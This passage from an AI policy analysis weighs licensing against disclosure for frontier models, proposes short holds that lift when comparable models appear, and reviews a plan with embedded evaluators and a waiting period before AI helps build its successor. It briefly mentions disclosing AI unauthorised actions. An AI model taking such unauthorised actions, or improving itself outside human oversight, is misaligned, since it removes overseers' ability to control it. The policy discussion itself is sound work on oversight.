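Evidence from other industries gives this some support. Guha and colleagues cite a study of international accounting standards, which found that compulsory reporting brought most of its benefits in places that had also strengthened enforcement. But they also cite research on American hedge funds, where disclosure helped without government enforcement because the investors were sophisticated. Large banks that buy AI services may resemble those investors, but potential victims of an attack do not, because they have no contract with the attacker's supplier and can't take their business elsewhere.

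Reports also have to be true. In 1994 congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels depended largely on the food industry, partly because regulators had given up random checks. The government has struggled to get complete reports even from its own agencies. After a 2020 order told them to publish lists of the AI they used, at most half of those with known uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system.

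Guha and colleagues still recommend that the government collect reports of harmful incidents, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and encourage independent audits to check companies' claims. Audits have limits too. The board that oversees the auditors of American public companies found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

Disclosure may also lead to stronger rules later. Cohen expects that publishing AI errors and unauthorised actions will affect how companies behave and increase public demand for regulation. Relying on disclosure to produce those rules would be risky if the first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

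### A gate also collects information

An applicant for a licence has to hand over test results. Guha and colleagues note that licensing schemes commonly require registration or disclosure first, so that officials have information on which to base a decision. This changes the earlier comparison, which credited licensing only with blocking models and not with the disclosure it requires.

Suppose a fifth of the value of full permission comes from the information it produces and the rest from blocking. With 20 models and 90% coverage, the blocking part is worth 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.10, and the information part is worth 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The total is 0.28, compared with 0.18 for disclosure alone. With equal coverage, a permission system that publishes its applicants' reports is worth at least as much as disclosure, before counting its drawbacks, including delays to useful models.

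However, officials may keep those reports confidential. Outside researchers, hospitals and rival laboratories then learn nothing from them, and much of the informational benefit is lost. A legislature that wants both benefits has to require publication separately.

Disclosure is also likely to cover more models than permission, because a lighter duty gives developers less reason to leave or stay away. No leading laboratory appears to have left California over its disclosure law. Lighter duties can also start at a lower threshold, as they do in Europe. Suppose that disclosure covers 90% of models and permission only 60%. With 20 models, permission is worth 0.12, all of it from information, and disclosure is worth 0.18. With five models or fewer, permission is still worth more, though only slightly more at five.

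This is probably the best argument for disclosure, but there is little evidence that the difference in coverage is large. Under weak legal pressure, Alibaba and DeepSeek published very little about risks and nothing about monitoring, and a foreign company that ignores licensing may ignore reporting too. Guha and colleagues warn that even a disclosure requirement works like a licence or a ban if it is so expensive that few companies can afford to comply.

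### Reports that help imitators

Publication can also help followers catch up sooner. Guha and colleagues warn that compulsory transparency could help foreign competitors if it makes American developers publish technical details. Companies already use the US Freedom of Information Act to learn about their rivals. If a report gives defenders two months' extra notice but lets followers catch up one month sooner, defenders gain only one month.

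Much of this is avoidable, because defenders and imitators need different facts. A hospital needs to know that a model can break into a common type of server and how to protect its own servers, while a rival laboratory wants to know which data and training methods produced the skill. Developers could publish the first kind of information and give officials the second in confidence. Even a test result alone shows rivals that something is possible, but a company that advertises its model reveals that on release day anyway.

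### Short holds and gates that open by themselves

A legislature can apply different rules to different developers and at different times. Requiring permission is most valuable when a model is new and has no equivalent, while disclosure keeps much of its value afterwards. One design would therefore hold back each new leading model for a short, fixed period and require disclosure throughout. As long as the hold is shorter than the time other developers would need to match the model, the authority gets the full delay. Defenders would use the model during the hold, and the public would get it afterwards unless officials showed a specific reason to extend the hold.

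Another design would end the hold as soon as a comparable model was freely available. The foreign availability test in American export law is a precedent. Such a rule would address one of the critics' main complaints by sparing domestic companies a restriction that no longer protected anyone.

Whether two models are "comparable" depends on which skill is measured. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on general benchmarks but far behind them at exploiting browser flaws. An authority would have lifted the hold in July if it had compared general scores, but not if it had compared the skill it was worried about. The law would have to specify the dangerous skill, who measures it, and a deadline for the result. Otherwise, officials could keep a useless hold in place by never testing the alternative.

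A rule like this would also let a foreign developer end an American hold by publishing its weights. That is uncomfortable, but the release would destroy most of the hold's value anyway. Other duties, such as monitoring customers and reporting incidents, could still apply to an American company even after a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model.

### Amodei's plan for internal use

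Amodei's essay of November 2026 combines permission, disclosure and controls on what companies do with their own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down. He sets out five principles for American legislation, which Stanton describes:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
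2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

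The plan covers models that a company never releases, which a release licence alone would not cover. The evaluators would also make misleading reports harder to file, because they could talk to the engineers and see the systems themselves. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule, and wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability alone is not enough. Courts can award money only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

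The power to block a model still needs a test of what counts as unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects these judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland still supports the power because it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work, but would prefer to cap the computing they use for AI research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains more generally that nobody has worked out what "pacing" means or how a government would enforce it.

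The most specific part is the speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Both Lifland and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect of such waits. The table shows the estimated delay to three milestones, with Lifland's results in the first two columns of results and Gould and Bostock's in the last.

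| Wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses the wide uncertainty. The total delay can exceed 60 days because each successive model has to wait. The delay isn't much longer because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company continues its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

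Only postponing the start of a training run achieves much less. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Lifland estimates that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues. This estimate covers only timing, and better protection against theft may be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

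A waiting period still gives some protection against accidents if only American companies observe it, because each company has longer to examine its own model before relying on it. It does less to ensure that a careful developer reaches superintelligence first. If Chinese laboratories did not wait, a four-month delay would use up much of the American lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and therefore wants an international agreement. Amodei wants to protect the lead by keeping chips and remote computing from China, guarding model weights and cracking down on distillation.

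In September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At the rate in Gould and Bostock's 60-day estimate, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months after each model. The wait would probably have to be longer, since their two estimates suggest that each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. Six months is already longer than several of the measured lags of open-weight models, so an American company might still be forbidden to use its own model for research when a foreign rival could download an equally good one and start work.
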